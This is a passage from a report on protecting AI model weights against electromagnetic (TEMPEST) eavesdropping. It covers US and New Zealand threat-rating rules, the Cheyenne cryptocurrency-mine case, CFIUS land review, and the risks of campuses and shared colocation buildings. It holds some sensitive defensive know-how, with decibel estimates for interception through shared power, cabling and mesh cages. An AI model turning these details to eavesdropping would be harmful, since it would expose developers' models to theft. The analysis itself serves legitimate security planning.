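Outside the United States, the location's threat rating and the classification of the information together determine whether the 1993 instruction requires a review:

| Information processed | High threat | Medium threat | Low threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified only | Review | No countermeasures allowed | No rule in the legible text |
| Secret | Review | Conditions redacted | Review if within 200 meters of a listed country's premises (probably), or if a partly redacted condition applies |
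| Top Secret | Review | Conditions redacted | Review |

These rules come from paragraphs that NSTISSC marked Confidential. NSA released parts of them, and whoever transcribed the document for the web recovered more words from under the crayon redactions. The transcriber marked these words in red, but plain-text copies lose the color, so their readers cannot tell which words NSA meant to release.

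State Department policy also supports the high-threat rule. A June 2000 passage in the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* requires TEMPEST countermeasures in proportion to risk at facilities that process classified information, and extends this to unclassified information "in the highest threat environments". Another rule requires agencies to follow the department's computer security policies even for unclassified work done in the restricted part of a post with a critical technical threat.

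Neither rule gives a reason for protecting unclassified information. The most likely reason is that a hostile host government can eavesdrop with little effort or risk. It may control the building next door, the telephone company and the police, so it can leave a receiver running for years without fear of arrest. Even routine correspondence may then be worth collecting.

Most of the text defining the three threat levels is missing. The legible words in the medium and low definitions refer to the discovery of an exploitation, so officials probably considered how much a government would lose if the United States caught it. A government that depends on American goodwill has more to lose than one that is already hostile.

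The medium-threat rule works poorly for valuable unclassified data. If a US agency kept an unclassified AI model in a medium-threat country, at a facility that processed nothing else, the instruction would forbid countermeasures there, even if the model had cost a billion dollars to train. The drafters evidently used classification as a measure of value, which is reasonable for government papers but not for model weights.

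### The 200-meter test

Other countries' embassies can pose a threat even when the host country is rated low, which is presumably why the 200-meter test applies to Secret facilities in low-threat locations. The test probably covers embassies and consulates, because the corresponding factor in the review concerns foreign "establishments".

An embassy is a good place for a receiver because international law forbids the host country's police to enter and search for it or remove it without the head of mission's consent. The embassy's grounds therefore always fail the legal test for inspectable space, no matter how helpful the host government is.

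A US office that processes Secret information 180 meters from a listed country's embassy needs a review because of its proximity. An identical office 220 meters away doesn't need one on this ground, although its radio signals would be less than 2 dB weaker at the embassy.

The cutoff is therefore best understood as a way to limit the number of reviews. By ANSSI's estimates, it leaves a fair margin for signals that travel through the air but not for those that travel along pipes and cables.

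The test's larger weakness is that it seems to cover only premises that officials can link to a listed country. An intelligence service can rent an apartment 40 meters away through a company with no visible connection to its government. A CTTA would consider unlisted countries during a review, but a Secret facility in a low-threat host country with no listed country's premises nearby may never be reviewed.

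The SCIF specifications are looser. In them, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises that extra countermeasures may be necessary in areas where countries with a high or critical technical threat rating have diplomats, but it sets no distance. This guidance also applies inside the United States, where Washington and New York have many foreign missions.

The specifications also call it critical to identify the other occupants of shared and adjacent buildings, but warn officials not to collect information on Americans in violation of Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence activities. A security officer can read the names on a lobby directory, but finding out who controls an American company listed there may require an investigation that the officer has no authority to conduct.

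### Why NSA replaced the FBI's list

As first issued, the 1993 instruction relied on the FBI's National Security Threat List to identify the countries that mattered. The FBI had designed the list for its own investigations. One part named eight kinds of activity that the FBI would investigate whenever it found them, including terrorism, weapons proliferation, economic espionage and "perception management". The other part was a classified list of countries.

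The TEMPEST Advisory Group agreed while drafting the instruction that this list needed replacing. According to the September 1995 memorandum to holders of the instruction, the list had been the best source available, but the FBI had compiled it without considering whether a country could exploit emanations. The group wanted a list based on a foreign government's ability and motivation to carry out a TEMPEST attack against the US government, and NSA's threat office researched and produced one.

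In a hypothetical example, Country A sponsors terrorism and buys missile parts illegally, but it has no engineers who can recover data from radio noise. Country B has never sponsored an attack, but it has an excellent signals intelligence service and has used it against American diplomats. A general list of national security threats might include A and omit B. Officials using that list would review the office next to A's embassy, even though A could not exploit the office's signals, and might overlook the office next to B's embassy.

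Ability and motivation both matter. A list based only on ability would include nearly every advanced economy, since they all have good radio engineers, and would bring back some of the unnecessary reviews the reforms had tried to end. One based only on motivation would include governments that want to listen but cannot.

The list NSA compiled may have been narrower than the one the group wanted, because it covered countries with a record of hostile intentions and of exploiting emanations. It might have left out a government that had the ability and motivation to exploit emanations but had never been caught doing so.

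In addition to the proximity test, the correction sheet amended the definition of a high-threat environment and one of the conditions for reviewing facilities in medium-threat countries. A country's record of exploiting emanations therefore probably affected how it was rated as a host as well as how it was treated as a neighbor.

### The annual assessment

The National Manager must publish an annual assessment of the TEMPEST threat at home and abroad. The assessment for foreign locations was an annex to the instruction and rated them high, medium or low. NSA withheld seven pages when it released the rest of the file, so the public cannot see how each country was rated.

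The cover memorandum shows that the annex did not come out every year. Vice Admiral J. M. McConnell, the National Manager, issued a new version on 13 March 1995 and told recipients to destroy the previous one, which dated from June 1991 and was last updated in September 1991. For about three and a half years, reviewers had apparently relied on ratings that predated the breakup of the Soviet Union. NSA may have sent out newer threat information by other means, but the memorandum does not mention any.

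### The State Department's threat list

The rules for building SCIFs abroad use a different rating, from the State Department's Security Environment Threat List (SETL). The list is published twice a year and covers four categories of threat at every US mission overseas, including political violence and crime, according to the department's *Intelligence and Threat Analysis*, which describes the office that runs the list. The other two categories are presumably human intelligence and technical threat, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's archived web page *Physical Security* names as categories to which the intelligence agencies contribute.

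The technical category covers attempts to get information by technical means. The State Department's *Definitions of Diplomatic Security Terms* (2003) describes a technical penetration as the unauthorized interception of information by radio frequency, sound or emanations. The interception can use a path that the victim knows about, that arose by accident, or that a spy secretly created. A high technical rating could therefore reflect a country's skill with hidden microphones more than any ability to exploit emanations.

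Terrorism and crime ratings are separate from the technical rating. A wealthy capital with a first-rate security service might have little street crime or political violence and still deserve a critical technical rating, while a city with frequent kidnappings and a weak government might have the opposite ratings. A company that relies on ordinary travel warnings to choose a data center site will learn about the danger to its staff but almost nothing about the risk of eavesdropping.

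US agencies attach different measures to different ratings. Under a 1994 State Department rule, a critical or high rating for human intelligence leads to a counterintelligence survey of the post. The rule takes the rating from the Composite Threat List, which seems to be an older name for the SETL or a closely related list. The U.S. Code provision *Designation of high risk, high threat posts* requires another classified list, mainly about physical danger to diplomatic posts.

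For a SCIF abroad, the technical rating and the vulnerability of the building together determine the construction category:

- Category I covers high-vulnerability buildings where the technical threat is critical or high.
- Category II covers low-vulnerability buildings where the technical threat is high.
- Category III covers locations where the technical threat is medium or low.

The wording does not cover a low-vulnerability building in a critical-threat location. Officials would presumably put such a building in Category I, since the alternative would be to treat a critical threat as a high one.

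The category affects how builders work and what happens in the finished rooms. A new SCIF in Category I must be inspected for hidden surveillance devices, while in Categories II and III the accrediting official decides whether to require an inspection. The specifications also prohibit secure working areas in Category I outside embassy compounds. These are rooms where staff may use but not store the most closely held intelligence.

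To decide what protection the SCIF needs against emanations, the CTTA must consult a separate NSA list with specific information on the technical threat, as well as the category. The SETL rates technical threats as critical, high, medium or low, while the 1993 instruction has no critical level, so a country rated high on one scale could be rated differently on the other.

### New Zealand's rule

New Zealand agencies do not have to look up a host country's rating to decide whether they need an assessment. Under GCSB's *Emanation Security Threat Assessments* (2025), part of the government's information security manual, any agency that deploys a system overseas to process information classified Confidential or above must contact GCSB, the country's signals intelligence and information security agency. GCSB helps the agency assess the emanation threat, and the agency must then install its equipment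 and cabling to match that assessment. The rule covers temporary and mobile systems as well as permanent ones.

For all other systems overseas, including unclassified ones, the manual recommends but does not require an assessment. Within New Zealand, agencies must seek one when they install radio transmitters alongside systems that handle information at Confidential or above. Equipment in secure areas in New Zealand must meet standards for electromagnetic interference, but not all of it needs TEMPEST testing.

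New Zealand requires an assessment for a Secret system in a friendly capital because the system is abroad. Under the 1993 US instruction, the same system might not get a review if no listed country had premises within 200 meters. In a medium-threat country, the US instruction forbids countermeasures at a facility that handles only unclassified information, while New Zealand's manual recommends asking GCSB.

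Under New Zealand's rule, an agency is less likely to miss a threat that has appeared since a list was last updated, because it has to ask for advice about the particular deployment. The rule also requires more assessments, which is easier for a country with few overseas missions than for one with hundreds. GCSB's advice may still depend on intelligence that is secret or out of date, and its guide to assessing TEMPEST threats is classified Confidential.

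US practice may have moved closer to New Zealand's. The overseas rule in the June 2026 checklist that STIG Viewer reproduces would cover even Hawaii and Guam, which the 1993 instruction counts as domestic. But the checklist accepts regional risk assessments, so it does not require a separate review for every site.

### Weaknesses of the ratings

Secrecy is the most immediate problem for a company. Under the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a set of building criteria, the SETL and its contents, including each country's threat category, are Secret. Information that links a TEMPEST vulnerability to a physical location is at least Confidential. A developer therefore needs cleared staff and a government sponsor to look up a country's rating before signing a lease there, whether in the Gulf or Europe.

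The government has good reasons to keep the ratings secret. A foreign service could learn from a published rating that the United States had detected its operations, and a high rating for a friendly country would cause a diplomatic dispute. Some information still gets out through the building rules. Outside the United States, workers who do the finishing work on a SCIF need Top Secret clearances in Categories I and II but only Secret clearances in Category III. A contractor who has to hire finishing workers with Top Secret clearances can infer that the technical threat is rated high or above.

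Ratings also change faster than buildings. The list is published twice a year, so about 40 editions will appear during a data center's 20 years of operation. A coup, a new alliance or the opening of an embassy could raise the threat long after construction ends. For SCIFs under an ambassador's authority, the specifications require a new survey when the technical rating rises. The operator still has to pay for the alterations that the survey shows are needed.

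GCSB's partial remedy is to install good cabling at the start, because retrofitting is very expensive and sound cabling will not need updating if the threat increases. The same reasoning supports buying extra land or replacing a section of metal pipe during construction, if these are cheap. It does not justify building a fully shielded hall in every country that might become hostile, which would bring back the blanket requirement that the United States abandoned.

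A single rating for a whole country can also hide large differences within it. If the SETL has no rating for the city where a SCIF is being built, builders use the rating for the nearest rated city in the same country. If the SETL rates only the capital, that rating applies to the whole country. The capital's rating probably overstates the threat from foreign embassies at a desert site 300 kilometers away, but it could understate the threat in a port city where a hostile state's companies run the docks and the telephone network.

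The hardest case is a friendly country in which a hostile intelligence service operates. The host government may not want to eavesdrop on American facilities but may welcome investment from a country that does. Its police could search a suspicious van outside the fence, but they may be reluctant to raid a business with powerful foreign owners. A low rating for the host could therefore be accurate about its intentions but a poor guide to who is listening.

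A partner country that would never pass on US military secrets might still want a copy of the best AI model on its soil, for its own companies or security services. NSA's 1995 criterion of hostile intentions toward US interests might not cover such a country. For model weights, a reviewer should ask what each nearby government would gain from a copy and what it would lose if it were caught trying to get one.

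## Single-tenant AI campuses in the United States

A single-tenant campus is controlled up to the fence by one developer or a landlord acting for it. A TEMPEST review of a large AI campus in the United States depends mainly on how far its data halls are from land that a stranger can use, and on who owns that land, because officials don't have to worry about a hostile host government.

### How much distance the land provides

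A square site of 1,000 acres, or about 4 square kilometers, is about 2 kilometers on each side, so its center is about 1 kilometer from the fence. In a strip of the same area, 4 kilometers long and 1 kilometer wide, the center would be only 500 meters from the nearest public ground.

Halls also take up space, so if a block of halls 1.2 kilometers on a side fills the middle of the square site, the outermost walls stand 400 meters from the fence. Total acreage is a poor guide to this distance, but a developer can measure it for a candidate site on an aerial photograph, from each hall to the nearest road, easement or neighboring parcel.

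For a single hall 200 meters square in the middle of a square plot, the land requirement grows quickly with distance:

| Distance from hall to fence on every side | Side of the plot | Land needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | 240 meters | 14 acres |
| 100 meters | 400 meters | 40 acres |
| 200 meters | 600 meters | 89 acres |
| 1,000 meters | 2,200 meters | 1,200 acres |

The first 100 meters of buffer around a data hall are cheap and put the hall at the edge of the most favorable distance band in the US guidance. Extending the buffer from 200 meters to a kilometer takes about 1,100 more acres and weakens a radio signal by 14 dB. Steel-framed walls can weaken the signal from one hall by more than that, so buying so much land only to keep eavesdroppers away rarely makes sense.

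### Land bought for other reasons

Developers buy large sites anyway, mainly because of electricity. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, calls limited power supply the main constraint on building data centers and cites an estimate that 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. A developer who cannot get enough power from the grid may build a power plant next to the data halls. Turbines, substations, cooling equipment and future halls all need room.

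If that land lies between the first halls and the fence, it also serves as controlled distance at no extra cost. The site's layout matters more than the land purchase itself. A developer who puts the generators around the outside and the most valuable model in the innermost hall gets much more controlled distance from 1,000 acres than one who builds beside the access road to save on paving.

A campus can lose the protection of distance when it expands onto land reserved for a second phase. If a new hall is built 40 meters from the fence and runs the same model, an eavesdropper will target the new hall, and the kilometer of land around the old one will no longer protect the model's weights. The developer could avoid this by using the outer halls only for less valuable work.

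A campus that uses a gigawatt of power also has transmission lines, gas pipelines, water mains and fiber routes running to it. Utility crews may have a right of entry to service each of these, and most provide a metal path that could carry signals off the site. On-site generation reduces dependence on outside power lines, but many developers will still want a grid connection for backup or to sell surplus power.

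An eavesdropper may be able to learn something from a data center's power line without an antenna. The American Security Project warns that attackers who controlled a data center's workload could make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts. Ordinary training also makes demand rise and fall as processors alternate between computing and waiting. A utility's meters might therefore record when a training run starts and perhaps how long its steps take. The readings would be very unlikely to reveal any weights, and on-site batteries could smooth out much of the pattern.

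Construction crews are a more serious problem, because a developer who builds in phases may have hundreds of workers on site for years while the first halls are running. Any of them could leave a receiver in a toolbox 10 meters from an operating hall. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires clearances or background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

The developer can make searches of vehicles and tools a condition of entry, and put a second guarded fence between the operating halls and the construction zone. The construction zone then remains inspectable space. Equipment installed as part of the building is harder for guards to inspect. American Security Project notes that power distribution units and cooling controllers come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. A sensor hidden in one of these devices would already be inside both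 fences.

### The cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne

Some campuses have less land around them. A Microsoft data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which supported the Pentagon, got a worrying neighbor in June 2022. MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought about 12 acres of vacant land nearby and built a cryptocurrency mine there (Mancuso, Hague and Schenck, 2024).

The Japan Times (2023) reported that the mine was next door to the data center and about a mile from an Air Force base that controls nuclear missiles. In August 2022 a Microsoft team warned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) that the location could allow the Chinese to "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". CFIUS is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

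MineOne did not notify CFIUS of its purchase until the committee's staff had followed up a public tip, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President’s Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024). Fortune (2024) repeats a New York Times report that the tip came from Microsoft. On 13 May 2024, almost two years after the purchase, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land and remove its equipment.

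The Treasury gave two reasons, how close the missile base was and the presence of specialized foreign-made equipment "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". It did not say that MineOne had spied on anyone and did not mention the data center.

The data center would have been the easier target for an eavesdropper collecting emanations. Suppose the 12 acres formed a square, about 220 meters on each side, and Microsoft's nearest hall stood 50 meters from the shared boundary. A receiver in the middle of the mine's plot would then be 160 meters from the hall, and one against the fence would be 50 meters away. The mine would also have been good cover, since people would expect it to be full of electronics running day and night. However, radio noise from its own machines would have made eavesdropping harder.

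### Which land purchases the government can review

CFIUS could act in Cheyenne because of the base. A 2018 law lets it review some purchases and leases of land by foreigners near sensitive government sites, even when the buyer or tenant isn't acquiring an American business. The Treasury's current rule, in the Federal Register (2024), applies this power within 1 mile of some listed military installations and within 100 miles of others. The rule added 59 installations to the list. Filing under these land rules is voluntary, so the committee may have to find a purchase itself.

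The one-mile distance is generous for emanations. A radio signal is about 18 dB weaker at 1 mile than at 200 meters, and published attacks on GPUs have worked only at much shorter distances. The 100-mile distance can only be meant to address other kinds of surveillance.

Private AI data centers do not have this protection. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm alert from late October, still describes the land test as whether a site is close to a listed military installation or within a covered port. CFIUS can add other sites to the list, but the law refers to sensitive facilities or property "of the U.S. Government". CFIUS therefore seems unable to add a company's campus on private land, though it might be able to add one on federal land.

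CSIS's *Deconstructing Biden’s Prohibition of a Wyoming Real Estate Transaction* points out that the land rules would not have covered MineOne's purchase if the plot had been a mile farther from the base. The operator of a data center with the same neighbor but no base nearby could have sent the same warning, but CFIUS would have had no power over the land purchase.

Another set of CFIUS rules covers investment in data centers themselves. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* explains that these rules can apply if the data center is at a submarine cable landing, develops critical technology, or holds Americans' sensitive personal data. They help prevent a hostile investor from buying into the campus, but they don't stop that investor from buying adjacent land.

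ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases of US Agricultural Land* describes a bill from Representative John Moolenaar that would give CFIUS more power over land purchases by foreign adversaries and expand the definition of a sensitive site. Its value to an AI developer would depend on whether that definition included private data centers. Another bill, H.R. 8711, would require the federal cybersecurity agency to identify data centers that deserve treatment as critical infrastructure, but that would not by itself let CFIUS review purchases of land near a data center.

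State law may currently be more useful, depending on the state. ArentFox Schiff counts at least 28 states with some restriction on foreign ownership of land or critical infrastructure. Arkansas bars certain foreign owners from holding any interest in a cryptocurrency mine, so it might have been able to stop a company like MineOne even with no military base nearby. For rural campuses, the Agriculture Department's records of foreign-held farmland could also help. The National Law Review reports that proposed rules would lower the reporting threshold to a 10 percent foreign interest, and that the department is responsible for comparing its land data with the records of bodies such as CFIUS.

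All of these rules work less well against a buyer who hides behind an American company, so the developer also has to watch the surrounding land. The land within a mile of the square 1,000-acre campus covers about 5,200 acres. Most developers couldn't buy that much, but they could monitor it through public deeds and building permits. The developer could also pay the closest neighbors for a right of first refusal, which would let it match any offer before they sold.

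### AI data centers on federal land

Federal land offers more distance and often has guards. In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. It then chose four for private development: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

In July 2026, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation (NNSA, 2026). The plan would also make more power available to the grid, so metal lines would probably still leave the site. The selection is not a final award, and the project still has to pass security evaluations, which would be a good time to decide where to put the data halls.

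The Idaho laboratory covers 890 square miles, or about 570,000 acres, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. If the site were square, its center would be 24 kilometers from the nearest edge. But public highways, including U.S. Route 20, cross the site, so the relevant distance is from the hall to the nearest highway. A planner could still leave several kilometers between them, far more than a commercial buyer could normally afford.

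The military is also offering land. On 19 November 2026, the Army asked for proposals to build private power plants, with data centers as an option, at nine bases including Fort Hood in Texas and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026), the Army's first preference for any data center is a secure facility that can support classified work, and its second is large halls for commercial-style AI computing. Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reports that the House defense spending bill would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations.

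A guarded federal perimeter is most useful for meeting the legal test for inspectable space. Federal guards already patrol the ground and usually have the authority to search vehicles and remove people, whereas a private developer would have to hire its own guards. If the perimeter belongs to a base on the CFIUS list, the committee can also review foreign purchases of land outside the fence.

These benefits depend on the location of the leased parcel and the terms of the lease. A base may prefer to lease land on its edge, with a separate entrance, so that construction crews and delivery drivers can avoid the main gate. The hall could then stand beside a public road, within reach of an eavesdropper there. As landlord, the base might also rent the next parcel to another company or leave all searches to the tenant, unless the lease forbids it.

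On federal land, the TEMPEST rules would apply to a hall that processes classified information for an agency, but not to a company's own unclassified model in the next hall merely because the Army or the Energy Department owned the land. A 2025 executive order directs that AI data centers at Energy Department sites be designated "critical defense facilities", but that designation does not by itself make the model weights classified or add the site to the CFIUS list.

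### The likely result of a review

If a CTTA reviewed the 1,000-acre campus as though its weights were government secrets, and the nearest hall stood 400 meters from the fence, the CTTA would probably not require shielding against signals that travel through the air. That distance is many times the range of any published attack on a GPU, and few American sites of that size have a known foreign listening post next door. The CTTA would still have reason for caution because the weights are valuable, the servers have no emanation ratings, and masking is weaker in a hall where all the machines work on one model.

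The CTTA would more likely ask for inexpensive measures against the remaining routes, such as plastic sections in water pipes, optical fiber without metal parts, and searches of anyone working near the running halls. If recordings at the fence and on the power lines during a training run showed a repeating pattern that changed with the model, the developer would have to find its source and might need to shield that part of the hall.

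The CTTA would probably reach a different conclusion about a hall in an industrial district, 40 meters from a warehouse with units for rent. That may be too close for unrated equipment, so the CTTA would order tests before accepting the site. If testers detected usable signals at the warehouse, the developer could rent the nearest units itself, move the most valuable model to a hall farther away, or pay for shielding. Renting the units would probably be cheapest, but it would work only if they covered all the uncontrolled ground within range.

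The same thing could happen to the rural campus if it grew. A second-phase hall near the fence, a new tenant on part of the site, or the sale of a neighboring farm to an unknown buyer would each justify a new review. The developer's own rules should require a new review after any such change, because no federal official has a duty to notice these changes.

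## Shared colocation buildings

In a colocation building, several customers rent space, power and cooling under one roof. An eavesdropper can become one of them and put a receiver in the same hall as the target's equipment, whereas an eavesdropper targeting a campus has to get near its fence.

AI developers use these buildings partly because they already have grid connections, which a developer could otherwise wait years to get. Some developers rent processors from computing companies that are tenants in the buildings. SF Compute's *Colo Requirements* (2026) lists the criteria a colocation building must meet to host one such company's machines. A developer who rents processors this way may have no contract with the landlord and no say over who the other tenants are.

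Colocation providers also took part in the technical work behind the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Their involvement suggests that some of them expect to host very sensitive models.

Other guidance offers little help with emanations in a shared building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* covers training sites with one tenant and one owner. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, discusses tenants who share computers but leaves buildings, power and cooling to a separate project.

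### From a cage to a whole building

Customers can rent anything from a few racks to an entire building. The distances in this table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | What the AI tenant rents | Where its right to inspect usually ends | Nearest place for a stranger's receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caged area | Racks inside a mesh enclosure in a shared hall | The mesh | The next cage, 1 to 3 meters away |
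| Private suite | A walled room with its own door | The walls, floor and ceiling | The next room, or the floor above or below |
| Leased floor | Every room on one floor | The floor and ceiling, and the doors to shared stairs and shafts | 3 to 5 meters above or below |
| Whole leased building | The building, and sometimes its yard | The outer walls, or the edge of the yard | Another building on the landlord's site, perhaps 30 meters away |

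Public examples that place a named AI model in a particular cage or suite are hard to find. One reason may be that customers' anonymity is part of their protection. *The data hall*, from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), asks customers to consider whether anything in the building reveals where their racks are.

Unless the AI tenant leases the whole building, the space next to it fails both tests for inspectable space. Interception there is practical, because a neighboring customer may lawfully install a sealed cabinet a few meters away and leave it for years. The landlord supplies that neighbor with a locked rack, steady power, cooling and a fast data line that can carry recordings away. The AI tenant also has no authority to find or remove a receiver. The landlord can usually enter the neighbor's cage for repairs or in an emergency, but normally has no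 right to open the neighbor's machines and look for one.

Under the 1995 US guidance, a colocation cage is about the worst place for unrated equipment, because it has less than 8 meters of inspectable space and shares a hall with other tenants. For unrated equipment, NSTISSC also recommends at least one meter between a classified processor and any machine that handles only unclassified or encrypted data, because signals could leak into the second machine's circuits. Racks on either side of a cage's mesh partition may be closer than that.

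### One kilometer compared with three meters

Suppose an eavesdropper moves a receiver from a hillside 1 kilometer away to a rack 3 meters away. In the far field, the gain is:

20 log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 50 dB

In the earlier estimate for a single server that just meets the FCC limit, the signal at 1 kilometer was about 12 dB below thermal noise. At 3 meters, the shorter distance makes the field more than 300 times as strong, which adds 50 dB. The signal gains another 20 dB because the building's steel frame is no longer in the way. Even if the antenna has to fit inside a rack and provides no gain, the signal is about 49 dB above thermal noise.

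Low-frequency fields weaken steeply near their source, so the same move attenuates them more. For a small source, it adds about 98 dB of attenuation at 1 MHz and about 150 dB at 24 kHz, which is near the top of the range in which a sensor on a GPU's power cable revealed a neural network's layers. A rack 2 meters tall is not a small source at a distance of 3 meters, so the real figures could differ considerably, but the added attenuation would still be very large.

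Other machines also mask a server much less from a receiver this close, as in the earlier estimate for a listener in the next room. A cage holds fewer machines than a full hall. Even against a distant listener, 100 similar servers provide only about 20 dB of masking, compared with 40 dB for a hall of 10,000.

A neighbor can also record for a year, which someone in a parked van could not do. If a server repeats the same operation every second, a year of recording captures about 31 million repetitions, and averaging them would in principle improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 75 dB. The full gain is unlikely because developers replace their models so often.

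This puts the neighbor within 6 meters, the distance at which researchers have recovered the structure of models running on single desktop graphics cards. It doesn't mean the neighbor could copy a model's weights, which nobody has publicly done with a large model from any distance.

### Why a mesh cage is not a radio shield

A colocation cage looks like a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio waves, but it has holes sized to stop hands and tools. For a single hole, a common rule of thumb is:

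shielding in dB = 20 log₁₀(λ ÷ 2L)

Here λ is the wavelength and L is the longest dimension of the opening. If the openings are 5 centimeters across, a panel with only one of them provides about 16 dB of shielding at 500 MHz, about 1 dB at 2.565 GHz and none at 5 GHz. A panel with thousands of openings provides less shielding.

Larger gaps let more signal escape. The mesh may stop short of the ceiling, and there may be no metal under the floor. A 2-meter gap along the edge of a door lets signals above about 75 MHz through with little reduction. Paint can keep neighboring panels from making electrical contact. Every cable or metal pipe that passes through the mesh can also carry signals out. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through thin steel mesh almost unaffected.

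CPNI recommends cages as an extra layer of protection around racks in shared halls, and they work well for that. A tenant who also wants radio shielding has to build it separately, because a shielded room needs continuous metal on all six sides, conductive seals around the door and a filter on every line.

### Wires, pipes and rooms in common

Power is probably the most important shared path. A colocation tenant cannot rely on the 1995 guidance's exemption from power-line filters when the transformer is in the landlord's plant room and also supplies the neighbors. If two cages draw power from the same distribution panel, a neighbor may be able to use its own socket, without an antenna, to record the small voltage disturbances the AI tenant causes.

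NSTISSC recommends a separate supply line for sensitive equipment. It also considers filters at each machine cheaper and generally more effective than one set for the whole facility. Backup power units can also help. A unit that converts incoming power to direct current and back again should block much of the signal, while some rotating units, in which a motor and generator share a shaft and housing, may not. Either kind must be installed between the tenant and the neighbor, because a unit upstream of both does not separate them.

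Grounding is harder to separate because electrical safety rules require the grounds of the building's equipment to be connected. Filters often divert unwanted signals to ground. NSTISSC warns that these signals may then circulate through several branches of the ground system and radiate from them. In a colocation building, one of those branches may lead to the neighbor's rack. An insulated ground wire running directly from the tenant's panel to the main switchgear reduces this risk, but the wire must still connect to the other grounds there.

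Liquid cooling brings pipes close to the processors. If the pipes are metal and run to a shared cooling plant, they may pass through other tenants' space. The pipes are part of the building, so the tenant needs the landlord's agreement to fit a nonconductive section where each one leaves the rented space.

Cable trays allow crosstalk, in which one wire picks up data from another close beside it. *Data Centre Security*, CPNI's guidance for owners, warns that crosstalk becomes more likely as owners add networks for cameras and door controls. A landlord's security system can therefore let signals escape. CPNI recommends separate cable routes, shielded or optical cable, and separate, filtered power. NSTISSC recommends a gap of 5 centimeters between wires that carry classified data and other wires, or 15 centimeters where they run side by side for more than 30 meters. A tenant may struggle to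 get even these gaps in a crowded overhead tray.

Many of the building's network connections meet in a meet-me room, where telecommunications companies link their equipment to one another's and to customers' racks. According to the owners' guidance, this room is part of the security perimeter, but landlords may refuse to show customers how they protect it. Tenants should encrypt all their traffic before it leaves their space, so only ciphertext reaches the room. Encryption does not protect against stray signals that a copper cable picks up near the processors, so tenants should also use optical fiber without metal parts.

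### Staff, technicians and visitors

A colocation landlord often has only a few employees on site. CPNI notes that they work alongside other customers' engineers and contract guards, cleaners and maintenance crews. A contractor may work for competing organizations at the same time, or stay for years with little or no further screening.

Many landlords also sell a service called remote hands, in which technicians replace drives or move cables for customers who are not on site. A technician with legitimate jobs in two cages could clip a sensor to the AI tenant's power cable on one visit and collect it on the next. Tamper-evident seals and an escort from the AI tenant's own staff make this harder. CPNI also suggests placing building equipment outside the data hall, so that repair crews have less reason to enter.

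Escorts cannot protect against people who never enter the AI tenant's space. The draft SL5 standard requires a continuous escort for anyone inside a protected area who lacks its highest private-sector clearance level. This rule would cover a remote-hands technician in the tenant's suite, but another customer's visitor can stand within arm's reach of a cage without entering it. Thiergart and colleagues allow unprotected areas in the same facility if they have no network path to the protected information, and call for radio shielding around the protected area. A tenant who follows the draft in a shared building therefore depends heavily on the shielding.

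### Remedies short of shielding a hall

Leasing the whole building is the cleanest remedy because it removes the other tenants. The lease should include the roof, basement and yard, or at least stop the landlord from renting them to anyone else. The landlord's technicians will still need access. If other customers occupy a building 30 meters away, a reviewer would still want to test how far the signals reach.

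A smaller tenant can rent the surrounding rooms as a buffer, though this is expensive for a small cage. An 8-meter buffer around a cage 10 meters square increases the total area almost sevenfold, from 100 to 676 square meters. Around a hall 50 meters square, the same buffer adds only about 75 percent. Neither figure includes the floors above and below. The tenant can use the buffer for offices, spare parts or less valuable computing.

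Moving the nearest neighbor from 3 meters away to 11 weakens the signal by only about 11 dB in the far field, but by up to 34 dB at low frequencies. A buffer is therefore most useful against low-frequency magnetic fields and against people who might reach through the mesh or touch a cable.

Tenant screening costs less. The AI tenant could ask for the right to approve anyone who rents an adjacent space and to know who ultimately owns each applicant. This would stop a company with open links to a hostile government. It would be less effective against a front company, or a computing company that sublets its racks to customers the landlord never meets. Existing neighbors would also keep the rights in their current contracts. The landlord needs screening too, since CPNI warns that shareholders from a hostile country could gain influence over a data center's security decisions.

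Of these measures, only inspection rights can turn a neighbor's space into inspectable space. The AI tenant's lease cannot give it the right to open a neighbor's cabinet, because the neighbor has not agreed to it. The landlord would have to include that right in each nearby customer's contract, then either exercise it for the AI tenant or let a trusted inspector do so. The clause should cover inspecting equipment before installation, searching at short notice afterward, and removing anything that could record emanations.

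Many customers would refuse to have their equipment searched, since they have secrets of their own. A search may also miss a receiver, because an eavesdropper can build one into an ordinary-looking server and a passive receiver emits little that would reveal it. Checking equipment on arrival is probably more useful than searching the hall later, because an inspector can open a machine before it holds anyone's data.

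Landlords are already used to customers setting conditions. SF Compute's contracts cite a fixed version of its requirements, and a landlord whose building falls short can commit to meeting them within an agreed period. A large AI tenant could add clauses on neighbors and inspections in the same way. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final version of NIST's draft may be included in contracts, which could make such requests more familiar. *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, from NPSA, the British agency that succeeded CPNI, advises customers to visit the site and to get security details under a confidentiality agreement during tendering. It also suggests that customers ask whether they can install their own detection systems around their racks, room or hall.

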